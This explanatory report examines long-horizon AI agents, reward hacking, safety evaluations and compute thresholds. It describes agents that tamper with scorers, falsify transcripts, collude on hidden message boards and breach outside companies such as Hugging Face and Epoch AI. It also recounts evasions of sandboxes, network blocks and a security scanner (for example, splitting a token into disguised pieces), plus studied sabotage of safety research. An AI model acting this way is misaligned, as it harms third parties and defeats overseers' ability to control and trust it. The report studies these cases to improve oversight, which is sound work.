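Recommenders like the imaginary video app also exist. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2019) described a reinforcement-learning system that picked from millions of videos on YouTube. Its reward included what a user watched over the following hours, and the system increased viewing time in live tests.

A system with this kind of reward could gain by changing its users' tastes as well as by serving them. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Evans and Kasirzadeh, 2021) tested this in a simulation where a program recommended political content to artificial users, whose views shifted with what they saw. The program learned to polarise users with its early recommendations, because polarised users clicked more predictably later. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts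 in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), simulated recommenders moved users towards tastes that were easier to satisfy, and a penalty on unwanted shifts reduced the effect.

In both simulations, the researchers wrote the rules by which users' tastes changed. The results show that a recommender trained to maximize long-term reward will change users' tastes if doing so increases its reward and it explores enough to discover how. They don't show how much real users' tastes can be changed, or whether any deployed system has learned to change them.

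Studies of real users have mostly looked at ranking by predicted engagement, which does not require a long horizon. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the posts that Twitter's algorithm chose for users with the most recent posts from the accounts they followed. The algorithm's choices contained more anger and hostility towards political opponents, and users did not prefer its political selections. This is good evidence that the algorithm's objective was misspecified. However, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a random group of Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes hardly changed.

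Neither study isolates the effect of the horizon. A platform could do this by giving different groups of users recommenders that differ only in the discount factor, then tracking what people want to watch as well as how long they watch. Without such an experiment, the claim that long-horizon recommenders manipulate people's tastes rests mainly on simulation.

### Language models that cheat on tests

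The evidence of exploitation is much stronger for language-model agents. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR describes running models from several developers on software and AI-research tasks. METR had tested the tasks on people and AI agents to make sure that the instructions were clear and cheating was difficult, but models still modified the tests or scoring code, or obtained an existing answer that the scorer used for checking.

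The rate of cheating depended heavily on the task. OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30% of its runs on a set of AI-research problems, but in under 1% of its runs on a larger and more varied set of tasks. METR thought this was probably because the model could see the whole scoring function in the first set. An average over many tasks can therefore hide the tasks on which cheating is easy and frequent.

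The models seemed to understand what people wanted. When METR asked o3 whether this behaviour matched the user's intentions, o3 answered that it did not. Adding an instruction to the prompt did not reliably prevent the behaviour either. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces a comparison of several prompt wordings. The original wording led to reward hacking in 80% of runs. A version that asked the model to use only methods the task's designer had probably intended led to it in 95%, though the increase may be due to chance.

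Cheating also distorts estimates of the length of tasks a model can complete. METR reported in June 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol appeared able to complete longer tasks when runs in which it cheated counted as successes than when they counted as failures. METR did not consider its figures for this model robust.

Reward can teach models habits that don't look strategic. MIRI recounts a case in which an OpenAI reward model happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained on those scores learned to mention such creatures, and the habit spread when OpenAI used their answers to train further models. This didn't require any model to know about the reward, which fits Turner's account of training.

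An Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), examined whether learning to cheat changes a model's behaviour elsewhere. The researchers gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding environments that Anthropic had used in real training and that they knew could be exploited. The model learned to cheat, as they had expected.

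At about the same point in training, the model also began to do worse on tests of quite different misbehaviour, though nobody had trained it to misbehave in these ways. When it worked on code for AI-safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs, for instance by writing a weak detector for reward hacking. When researchers asked about its goals, about half of its answers came with reasoning about how to appear well-behaved while pursuing something else.

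Ordinary safety training on chat conversations fixed the behaviour in chat but left much of it in place when the model acted as an agent. Three measures worked better: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. With the last measure, called *inoculation prompting*, the model still cheated at a very high rate, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%.

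This is hard to explain if the sabotage was a calculated way to get more reward, because permission to cheat did not change what earned reward. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its pre-training text to associate cheating with other bad conduct, and that permission removed that association. Their percentages do not estimate how often ordinary models behave like this, because the researchers chose exploitable environments and supplied the descriptions of cheating. The study shows that a flaw in the scoring of a coding exercise can lead to behaviour that undermines oversight, even if the agent never works out that undermining oversight would earn reward.

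### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems while trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure the hacking ability of several models, and had turned off the filters that normally block hacking. Each agent had to attack a practice target through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be broken into in the specified way, so many of the agents had impossible tasks.

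METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest public account of the agents' conduct. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI-safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts.

OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on 7 July, each supposed to work alone. The next day some of them found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared internal system. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had joined the main message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 95% of the agents involved in the attack were copies of one model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal research prototype not intended for release. The others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

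Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the right flag for any task without attacking the target. They held off submitting flags obtained this way because, after reading the benchmark's paper, they concluded that a scorer would check their transcripts and reject them. OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents could have received full marks at that point. Instead, they spent the following days trying to get around the check they expected.

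The agents divided up the work. One agent with a large budget sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some groups tried to swap the targets for easier ones, others tried to falsify their own transcripts, and others looked for information about the scorer. On 10 July an agent found working credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part in breaking into its systems on 11 July. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

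The agents obtained private database records and private code. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Many agents stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine. Hugging Face locked out the rest the following day.

OpenAI had warnings before the Hugging Face breach. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that in late May an internal team saw models reaching the open internet, and that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the agents also got into other outside systems.

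METR looked at the reasoning that agents had written before they acted. It selected 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour and had an AI model tag every reason each one gave.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
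| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR concluded that these agents mostly wanted to learn how the scorer worked rather than steal an answer key. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60% of them, and finding solutions or other agents' records was the main motive for about 30%.

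Many agents wrote that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task, and some questioned whether the attack was ethical, but these concerns rarely stopped them. One agent refused to take part, and another dropped a plan to email a real researcher after a third objected. METR's search found only three to six agents that considered telling a human what was going on, and none did.

At least a fifth of the agents were interested in tampering with their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. The falsifications METR found were small trials meant to fool the automated scorer. Agents at both companies also often reasoned about getting past automated security checks. METR found only rare and weak signs that the agents were trying to hide from people.

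METR warned that some of its findings may be wrong because it had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read most of the transcripts. It found that the model made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, which would make the agents look better than they were. The count of agents that joined the attack is probably more reliable than the explanation of why they joined.

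Like OpenAI, Anthropic has had agents get out of a test. According to Anadolu Agency, the company disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured evaluations. METR also mentions reports that other companies' agents improvised message boards.

### Were the agents seeking long-run reward?

OpenAI called the agents' actions misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. But a Hugging Face employee who helped write that company's analysis told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. Both descriptions fit an agent strongly directed at passing a test, but they don't show whether it was pursuing reward in the sense that Cohen's argument requires.

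There is some evidence that the ExploitGym agents were pursuing reward. Many had concluded that their task was impossible but kept working for a passing score, which an agent that cared only about the task would have no reason to do. But since they could not finish the task, they never had to choose between finishing it and getting reward, which is Turner's test for a reward optimiser. They may also have learned that satisfying the scorer is the task. OpenAI found, according to The Next Web, that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. Such training could produce an agent that seeks reward, but it could equally produce one with a strong habit of looking for loopholes.

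The agents' interest in credentials and infrastructure resembles instrumental convergence. They often had no clear idea how access to Hugging Face would help them, but hoped to find something they could use or share. However, their goal was narrow, and other agents were already urging them on.

The agents' generosity is harder to explain as simple reward-seeking. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably end their own run in failure, so that the others could learn about the scorer. Several reasoned that they had little to lose, because they thought the scorer would reject them anyway. One gave up a very large remaining budget after others pressed it to. Some set up a device to report on the scorer after their own run had ended, and noted that it would not help them. An agent that maximised only its own return would not do this. The agents may have valued the success of the whole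 group, which was mostly copies of the same model. One researcher offered a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI had trained the agents to cooperate in certain cases.

The incident also gives some indication of how far ahead the agents looked. Their plans took days, about as long as a run could last. An agent concerned with reward beyond the run would have had to consider the consequences of being caught, and OpenAI afterwards deactivated and encrypted the research model. Cohen expects such consequences to make a long-run maximiser behave well if it is too weak to take over. These agents attacked another company in a way its staff could detect, so they do not look like the agents he describes. They could still be maximisers with a horizon of one run, or maximisers that misjudged the risk.

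An agent with a short horizon can still be dangerous. In the pricing experiment, retaliation could not deter the programs with a low discount factor, because it came too late to count. Likewise, an agent that pursues reward only within the current run has less to gain from a lasting takeover, but the prospect of being shut down later gives it little reason to avoid doing damage now. Cohen's design for a short-horizon agent also puts it in a sealed room, whereas the ExploitGym agents could reach the internet.

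The evidence of resistance to control is weaker. The agents bypassed restrictions, falsified records and obtained administrator access to an internal system, all of which weakens oversight whatever the motive. But when Hugging Face cut off their access, the agents in METR's examples noted the loss and waited, or told the others that this line of work could not continue. They had also passed their notes to other agents as their own budgets ran out, instead of trying to keep themselves running. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge. METR completed that assessment before the incident, and it concerns what the agents could have done.

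Cohen's argument predicts that agents would not resist openly, so the absence of open resistance is little evidence against it. The transcripts are more informative than the outcome, because agents hiding a longer plan might have mentioned it in their reasoning. METR found no such plan, but it could not rule out that the AI models it used to read the transcripts had missed or understated something.

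Evidence about training would help more than further transcripts. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to rerun the models in similar situations, search the training data for similar earlier incidents, and ideally remove parts of the data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR could not do this at OpenAI because it had no access to the research prototype and the agreed scope of its investigation excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training.

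## Can safety tests tell a regulator whether such an agent is safe?

Safety tests can measure a model's *capabilities*, meaning what it can do when it tries, or its *propensities*, meaning what it tends to do when it has a choice. METR hoped someone would rerun OpenAI's research prototype in a situation like the Hugging Face attack, which would test its propensities. ExploitGym was a capability test, but what the agents did to get around the scorer was evidence about their propensities.

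According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), a company may add safeguards against misuse if its model scores high in hacking or biology, and may disclose the problem or delay a release if the model lies or exceeds its assignment.

A regulator could accept evidence that an agent cannot escape control or evidence that it never would, since either would make the agent safe in that respect. Developers long relied on evidence of inability. At the start of 2025, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* described their reasoning that a model that fails a biology quiz is unlikely to help anyone build a bioweapon. But scores were rising quickly. Two months after the release of a benchmark on biology research, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% at correcting errors in laboratory instructions, close to the score of about 79% for human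 experts with internet access. Buck Shlegeris, an evaluations researcher, predicted that arguments from inability would fail within a year. The Hugging Face attack suggests that he was nearly right about hacking.

Capability tests can still clear weaker systems. Cohen suggested on the Center for AI Policy's podcast that regulators list dangerous capabilities that would indicate an agent could escape control. A high score on a test for such a capability is strong evidence that the agent has it, but a low score is weaker evidence that the agent lacks it. The evaluator may not have found the right tools or prompts, and a model has an incentive to score low if it predicts that high scores will lead to restrictions. Once an agent clearly has the dangerous capabilities, only evidence about how it tends to behave can show that it is safe without further restrictions.

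### The testing dilemma

The most direct test of whether an agent would escape control is to give it the chance, but Cohen and colleagues doubt that this can work for sufficiently capable agents. As Cohen explained on the podcast, an agent given a real chance may take it and succeed, while an agent that can tell the chance is fake has a good reason to behave well, because people will release it into the real world only if it passes.

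The remaining option is to give the agent a fake chance to escape that it believes is real. Developers could run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, and shut it down if it did something it thought would free it. Cohen agreed that this should work as long as the agent is deceived, but objected that it would stop working without warning. Researchers could spend years showing that the method works on the best agents of the day and still learn nothing from this about the first agent to see through the trick.

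The argument assumes that the agent has something to gain after the test. An agent that cares only about reward in the current episode gains nothing from being released later, so it would take a fake chance to escape if doing so raised its reward now. Tests should therefore reveal more about agents with short horizons than about the long-horizon agents that Cohen wants to regulate.

An agent that can't tell whether it is being tested will miss real opportunities if it passes up every one that might be fake. Developers could run many realistic tests, so that the agent would suspect that even a real opportunity was fake. However, a patient agent could wait for an opportunity that testers would find too expensive to fake, such as control over a large data centre.

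### What a clean record is worth

A calculation shows how much the information a regulator gets from safety tests depends on whether the agent recognises them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an agent is disposed to misbehave. If it is, it misbehaves in 5% of the tests it does not recognise and in none of those it does. An agent without the disposition never misbehaves.

If an agent disposed to misbehave recognises 99% of tests, it misbehaves in any given test with probability 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. Its chance of passing all 1,000 tests is 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 61%. Among 1,000 agents, 100 would have this disposition, and about 61 of them would pass, along with all 900 harmless agents. An agent that passes therefore has a 61/961, or about 6.3%, chance of being disposed to misbehave.

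In general, if the agent recognises a share *a* of its tests, the probability after *n* clean results is:

0.1 × qⁿ / (0.1 × qⁿ + 0.9), where q = 1 − 0.05 × (1 − a)

| Share of tests recognised | Probability of the disposition after 1,000 clean tests | Clean tests needed to lower it to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | practically zero | 47 |
| 90% | 0.07% | about 480 |
| 99% | 6.3% | about 4,800 |
| 99.9% | 9.6% | about 48,000 |
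| 100% | 10% | no number is enough |

More tests help only if the agent has a separate chance of being fooled by each one. Suppose all the tests share a detail that reveals they are tests, such as the same fictional company, and there is a 99% chance that the agent has spotted it. Then 1,000 clean results lower the 10% chance that the agent is unsafe only to about 9.9%, and a million more would make almost no difference. An evaluator would learn more from a few tests built in different ways.

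The 5% figure also matters. An agent waiting for a good chance to take control would ignore most minor temptations even if it thought they were real. A regulator would therefore learn little about it from tests that offer only minor temptations, whether or not the agent recognised them as tests.

The assumption that the agent never misbehaves in a test it recognises matters even more. If it misbehaved in 1% of the tests it recognised, 1,000 clean results would lower the 10% to about three in a million, even if it recognised 99% of tests. Researchers can study current models to see whether recognising a test leads to good behaviour.

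### Do models behave better when they recognise a test?

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, has studied *scheming*, in which a model covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. In *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), Apollo says that it showed in 2024 that leading models could scheme in controlled settings, and that it worked with OpenAI in 2025 to find out how well OpenAI's training methods reduced scheming. By May 2026, evaluation awareness had become a growing problem for such tests, according to Apollo's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026).

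Google's Gemini 4 Argon appears to continue the trend. After reading Google's safety report on the model, thezvi concluded in *Gemini 4 Argon* that its evaluation awareness was much higher, but found mixed evidence on how much this affected the results. One way to measure awareness is to count how often a model writes in its reasoning that it may be in a test, but this count can be too low because a model may recognise a test without writing this down.

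OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with high rates of "metagaming" respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, contrary to the usual expectation. Metagaming roughly means reasoning about the test itself as well as the task. OpenAI's experiments suggest that what a model thinks the test is for can help explain the difference. For example, a model might treat a warning in a test as an obstacle it is supposed to get past.

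The tests made those models' behaviour look worse than it was, but models that scored better also tended to do better in real use, so the scores were still useful for comparing models. This is a good reason not to dismiss today's propensity tests. It is less reassuring about a future agent that deliberately hides its intentions, because such an agent could get the best score.

The ExploitGym agents also knew they were in a test. This made them careful about what they expected the scorer to check, but it did not make them behave well in general. An evaluator might therefore learn something by checking for behaviour the agent does not expect anyone to look for.

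OpenAI expects more capable models to be better at noticing made-up data and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular response. The next generation of models may recognize a test environment that fooled the last one, so evaluators need to keep making their tests more realistic. Using real systems is the easiest way to do this, but it creates a different problem.

### When a test affects other people

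In October 2026, Trajectory Labs, an AI-safety research company, ran a test in which agents attacked the website of Epoch AI, the group behind the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in which agents probed the site and impersonated staff. It reports that the agents accessed no private data.

According to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, an Italian news report, Trajectory tested whether agents running on Gemini 4 Argon would do unauthorised things when faced with an impossible task, with the model's built-in protections switched on. It asked them for the official answers to FrontierMath problems that did not exist, and repeatedly told them never to stop or give up. Trajectory identified the model, and Epoch has not independently confirmed the identification.

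On 20 October, about 40 agents began probing Epoch's site for administrator passwords and records of FrontierMath evaluations. Epoch noticed and set up a hotline where the agents could write to its staff. In three hours they sent 487 messages, some signed with the names of real employees, and made 36,411 requests to an address Epoch had planted. They also tried to make the site's database run their commands. Trajectory discovered all this when it read the agents' transcripts, and told Epoch the next morning.

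The two organisations moved the test to a local copy of the site. On 23 October, some agents detected that they were on a copy, found the real site's address and connected to it directly. When the researchers blocked the addresses in use, one agent switched to a different address. When Trajectory changed its network settings to prevent direct connections, an agent fetched public pages through an outside web-reading service. The agents also used a shared store of software packages as a message board to exchange ways of getting around the restrictions.

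Testing on the real site was realistic, but it put Epoch at risk without its agreement. Using a copy should have protected Epoch, but some agents could tell it was a copy and looked for the real site. Cohen would expect the opposite from a capable agent that was hiding its intentions. These agents behaved more like the persistent ones in ExploitGym.

From 26 October, Epoch agreed to further experiments knowing that the agents would have internet access, and its real site received more than 65,000 requests. Trajectory also ran agents in an isolated environment with no network connection. The agents tried to switch off a simulated control that blocked network access, and succeeded in all three complete runs. Because the control was fake, the test revealed this behaviour without exposing anyone to it. A well-isolated test can therefore still be informative for current models.

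Nobody had told the agents to attack a website or impersonate people. But Trajectory had chosen an impossible task and kept urging them on, so the results do not measure how often such agents would do these things in ordinary use.

Trajectory admitted that it had experimented without the affected organisation's consent and had relied too heavily on the model's built-in protections. It suspended all its misalignment tests on 2 November. According to IT之家's *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 安全测试失控*, a Chinese news report, Trajectory now advises researchers to use fully isolated sandboxes, even for publicly available models and for tests unrelated to hacking. It has also begun to write safety standards for these experiments, because the industry has no shared ones.

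The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' hacking ability with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine test in which agents took sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic, after incidents of its own, temporarily stopped many tests that gave models internet access and added live monitoring to web-search tests that still needed that access. These precautions protect outsiders, but isolating a model makes the test less like the conditions in which people will use it.

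### What longer use revealed

A test can also miss a problem because it is too short. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, prompting them as a user with a question would. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that when staff used a model designed to work on its own for very long periods, it did things that existing tests had not revealed, and OpenAI paused access to it.

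In one case, the model found a faster way to train a small language model, a task based on a public competition. OpenAI had told it to post the results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the model followed the competition's instructions to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted the results publicly. Earlier models had given up on this step.

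In another case, a security scanner blocked the model from using an authentication token, a string of characters that works like a password. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them while its program ran, so the scanner never checked the whole token. It told the user it was doing this to get around the scanner. Because each step could look acceptable on its own, OpenAI built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session.

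These failures can happen even when a model isn't hiding its intentions. They occurred partly because models became worse at remembering their instructions during long sessions, and training them to remember improved their behaviour. OpenAI also turned the incidents into new tests, and found that models that improved on them behaved more safely in use. A regulator could therefore reasonably ask whether a developer's tests run for as long as the agent will.

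OpenAI replayed some of the situations with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. In one missed case, the model, without a good reason, connected to the same user's other computers and tried to reach some of other employees' computers. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the weeks that followed. OpenAI's report covers internal use of one model, and the company graded its own results.

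OpenAI concluded that developers should release models in stages, starting with a small, closely monitored group and keeping the ability to withdraw access. Staged release adds evidence that no fixed set of tests can provide, and it works well for failures that models don't try to hide. It works less well against an agent that waits for wider access before seizing control, like the one in the earlier 1,000-step example, because the agent would behave well until it had that access. Each stage also exposes people to whatever the tests missed, so the first stages have to be small enough for developers to contain a failure.

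### Looking inside the model

A *black-box* test uses only the model's inputs and outputs. With *white-box* access, evaluators can also examine its internal calculations, and Apollo argues that they now need this access to test for loss of control. For example, they could look for internal signs that a model has recognised a test, then suppress those signs and see whether its behaviour changes. This could weaken the dilemma, because the agent would have to hide its intentions from people who could examine and alter its internal workings.

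Apollo also wants evaluators to look beyond the finished model. It proposes that developers should be able to support four claims about *subversion*, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the methods that keep it or its successors under control:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests did not find a propensity for it.
3. The model never attempted it during internal deployment.
4. Monitoring would detect reasoning about it.

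The dilemma mainly affects the second claim. Evaluators can check the first claim by examining the training environments and the behaviour they rewarded, even if the finished model can recognise a test. They might find that the model was rewarded for exploiting the environment, as OpenAI found in its own training. But if subversion grew out of rewarded cheating, as in the experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, a search for rewarded subversion could miss the cause.

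The fourth claim depends on whether a model's written reasoning reveals what it is doing. In thezvi's reading of Google's report, Argon's reasoning is readable by default, but the model can often evade monitoring when it has an incentive to. Evading monitoring makes the model worse at hard tasks. If that remains true, monitoring may be most reliable for plans that require a lot of reasoning, which probably include a takeover. But a more capable model might need to write down less of its reasoning, so evaluators would have to repeat the measurement for each new model.

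### Who tests, and on what terms

A developer knows its model best but has a commercial reason to conclude that the model is safe. Outside evaluators bring different expertise and can think of tests the developer would not. But they depend on the developer for access, and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy has warned that tighter security will make access harder.

An evaluator can be financially independent of a developer without controlling what it examines. When METR (2026) investigated the Hugging Face incident, it took no payment from OpenAI, although it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, and OpenAI's planned fixes were out of scope.

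In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. The signatories say that AI companies should not own, govern or do other significant business with these evaluators, and that no payment should depend on the findings. They want evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose their methods and the terms of their access. They also want each company to admit several organisations and let them publish their disagreements.

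OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. thezvi describes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, with access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems, and will publish two reports. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but cannot request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

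thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give them the same level of access as employees. The restriction on information from employees could matter a great deal, since staff may be the first to know about a warning that the company ignored. But Apollo can say publicly when OpenAI refuses to confirm something, which gives readers at least some indication of what is missing.

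Independent testing also requires keeping the test questions from the developer, because a company that sees them in advance can train its model to answer them, deliberately or not. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that the evaluation organisation AVERI has run a pilot with Google in which Google could not see the test prompts. Hiding the prompts prevents the company from training on them, but the model may still recognise that they are part of a test.

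Better access will not settle how to measure the risk. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that the field is ready for audits, because companies rarely make standard safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Apollo Research (2026) tries to fill part of this gap in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* by asking developers to state specific claims, which evaluators then try to verify or disprove. That would make disagreements easier to identify, but evaluators would still need a valid way to test each claim.

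Cotra proposes publishing the evidence instead, so that outsiders do not have to rely on an evaluator's private judgement. For propensity tests, that evidence would have to include more than the pass rate. In the worked example, the same 1,000 clean results could remove almost all of the original 10% doubt or almost none of it, depending on how often the agent recognised the tests and how it then behaved. A regulator would also need estimates of both, and a description of how the tests differed from one another and how long they ran.

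## Can limits on computing power pick out the agents that matter?

Nobody can run long and varied tests on every AI model, so regulators need an easy way to choose which models to test this thoroughly. The European Union, California and New York all start with *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single step such as one multiplication. A *compute threshold* is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply.

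The case for regulating long-term planning agents applies to systems that are both very capable and far-sighted, but compute indicates only capability. In the pricing experiment by Calvano and colleagues, a higher discount factor led to far more collusion, even though the programs did the same arithmetic in every period. A compute threshold can at best pick out models that are capable enough for their horizon to matter.

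### The original case for counting compute

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argued that training compute was the best available first filter for general-purpose AI models. A developer can estimate it before training starts, because a large run takes many chips and careful planning. The calculation is also simple. One Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations, so a thousand chips would need about a year to reach 10²⁵.

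Compute also indicates how much a developer is spending. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million and 10²⁶ about $70 million, so thresholds at those levels would not affect universities and small firms.

Most importantly, compute had tracked capability. Researchers had found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute spent on a model and how well it predicted text. Better prediction usually went with better performance on useful tasks, and a more capable model can do more harm. Each of these links is loose, and Heim and Koessler called compute a very crude proxy for risk. They wanted a compute threshold to trigger notification and closer examination. The safeguards a model needed would then depend on tests of its capability. They preferred compute as the first filter partly because it is hard to game. A company might lower a model's score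 on one benchmark without making it much less useful, but cutting compute generally makes the whole model worse.

They also advised regulators to count only the compute used in *pre-training*, the large initial run, and to ignore fine-tuning and other later training. The scaling laws did not cover later training, and developers repeat it so often that measuring every version would be a burden. Later training also used little compute, usually about 1% of the pre-training amount and up to about 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from a small robotics model called Swift. But they acknowledged that improvements made after pre-training could add as much capability as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

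### What the thresholds include

The EU's AI Act counts more than pre-training, despite the advice to count only that. It presumes that a general-purpose model is among the most advanced, and so poses "systemic risk", once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act's preamble counts "pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning" toward this total. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should, as a general rule, count "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities".

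If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the compute for all 100, unless the data is publicly accessible. The Commission does not explicitly mention an agent's attempts at a task, but they are also generated data, so the natural reading is that developers should count both failed and successful attempts. Developers can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of separate reward models, such as those that predict human ratings.

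California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same threshold and wording, as amended by the New York Legislature's *A. 9449*. Neither law mentions generated data, but it would be odd to exclude the computing used for an agent's attempts, since it cannot learn by reinforcement without them. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that later training can push a model over the threshold even if pre-training did not.

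The same amendment removed a provision on *distillation*, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. The EU guidelines also let a developer ignore the compute that went into the larger model. A company could therefore train a large long-horizon agent and distil its behaviour into a smaller model that stays below the threshold, although the threshold would still apply to the larger agent.

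All three thresholds apply only to general-purpose models. The Commission gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP solely to play chess or video games, which the rules for general-purpose models don't cover. The California and New York definitions require a broad data set and "generality of output". A reinforcement-learning agent built only to run an electricity grid could plan years ahead, use any amount of compute and still not meet these definitions. Such an agent is closer to Cohen's concern than a chess program is, because its work involves real machines and people. The AI Act's separate rules for high-risk uses of AI might cover it, but those rules don't depend on compute.

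A developer whose model exceeds the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP can argue that the model is not among the most advanced, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission could use this power on a long-horizon agent that needed little compute, but only if it knew the agent existed.

### A long-horizon run below the threshold

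Suppose a company takes an existing language model that uses 100 billion (10¹¹) adjustable numbers, called active parameters, to process each token, which is a word or part of a word. The company has the model make 10 million attempts at long software tasks. Each attempt is 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, so the total is 10¹² tokens.

Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter. Learning from it takes about six, because the computer runs the model forwards again and then works backwards to adjust the parameters. The Commission also suggests using six to estimate the compute of large language models.

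generating = 2 × 10¹¹ × 10¹² = 2 × 10²³ FLOP

learning = 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²³ FLOP

total = 8 × 10²³ FLOP

The total is 8% of the EU threshold and 0.8% of California's. If the original model took 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, the combined total is 5.8 × 10²⁴, below both thresholds. The company would need 125 million attempts for this training alone to reach the EU threshold, and 1.25 billion to reach California's. The formula leaves out the work of relating each token to the ones before it, which is substantial in attempts this long. Even if that doubled the total, the run would reach only 16% of the EU threshold.

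This kind of training can therefore turn a model below the threshold into a long-horizon agent that is still below it but might be considerably more capable than is typical for its compute. If the training helped as much as a fivefold increase in compute, the low end of Heim and Koessler's range, the agent would perform like a model trained with 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

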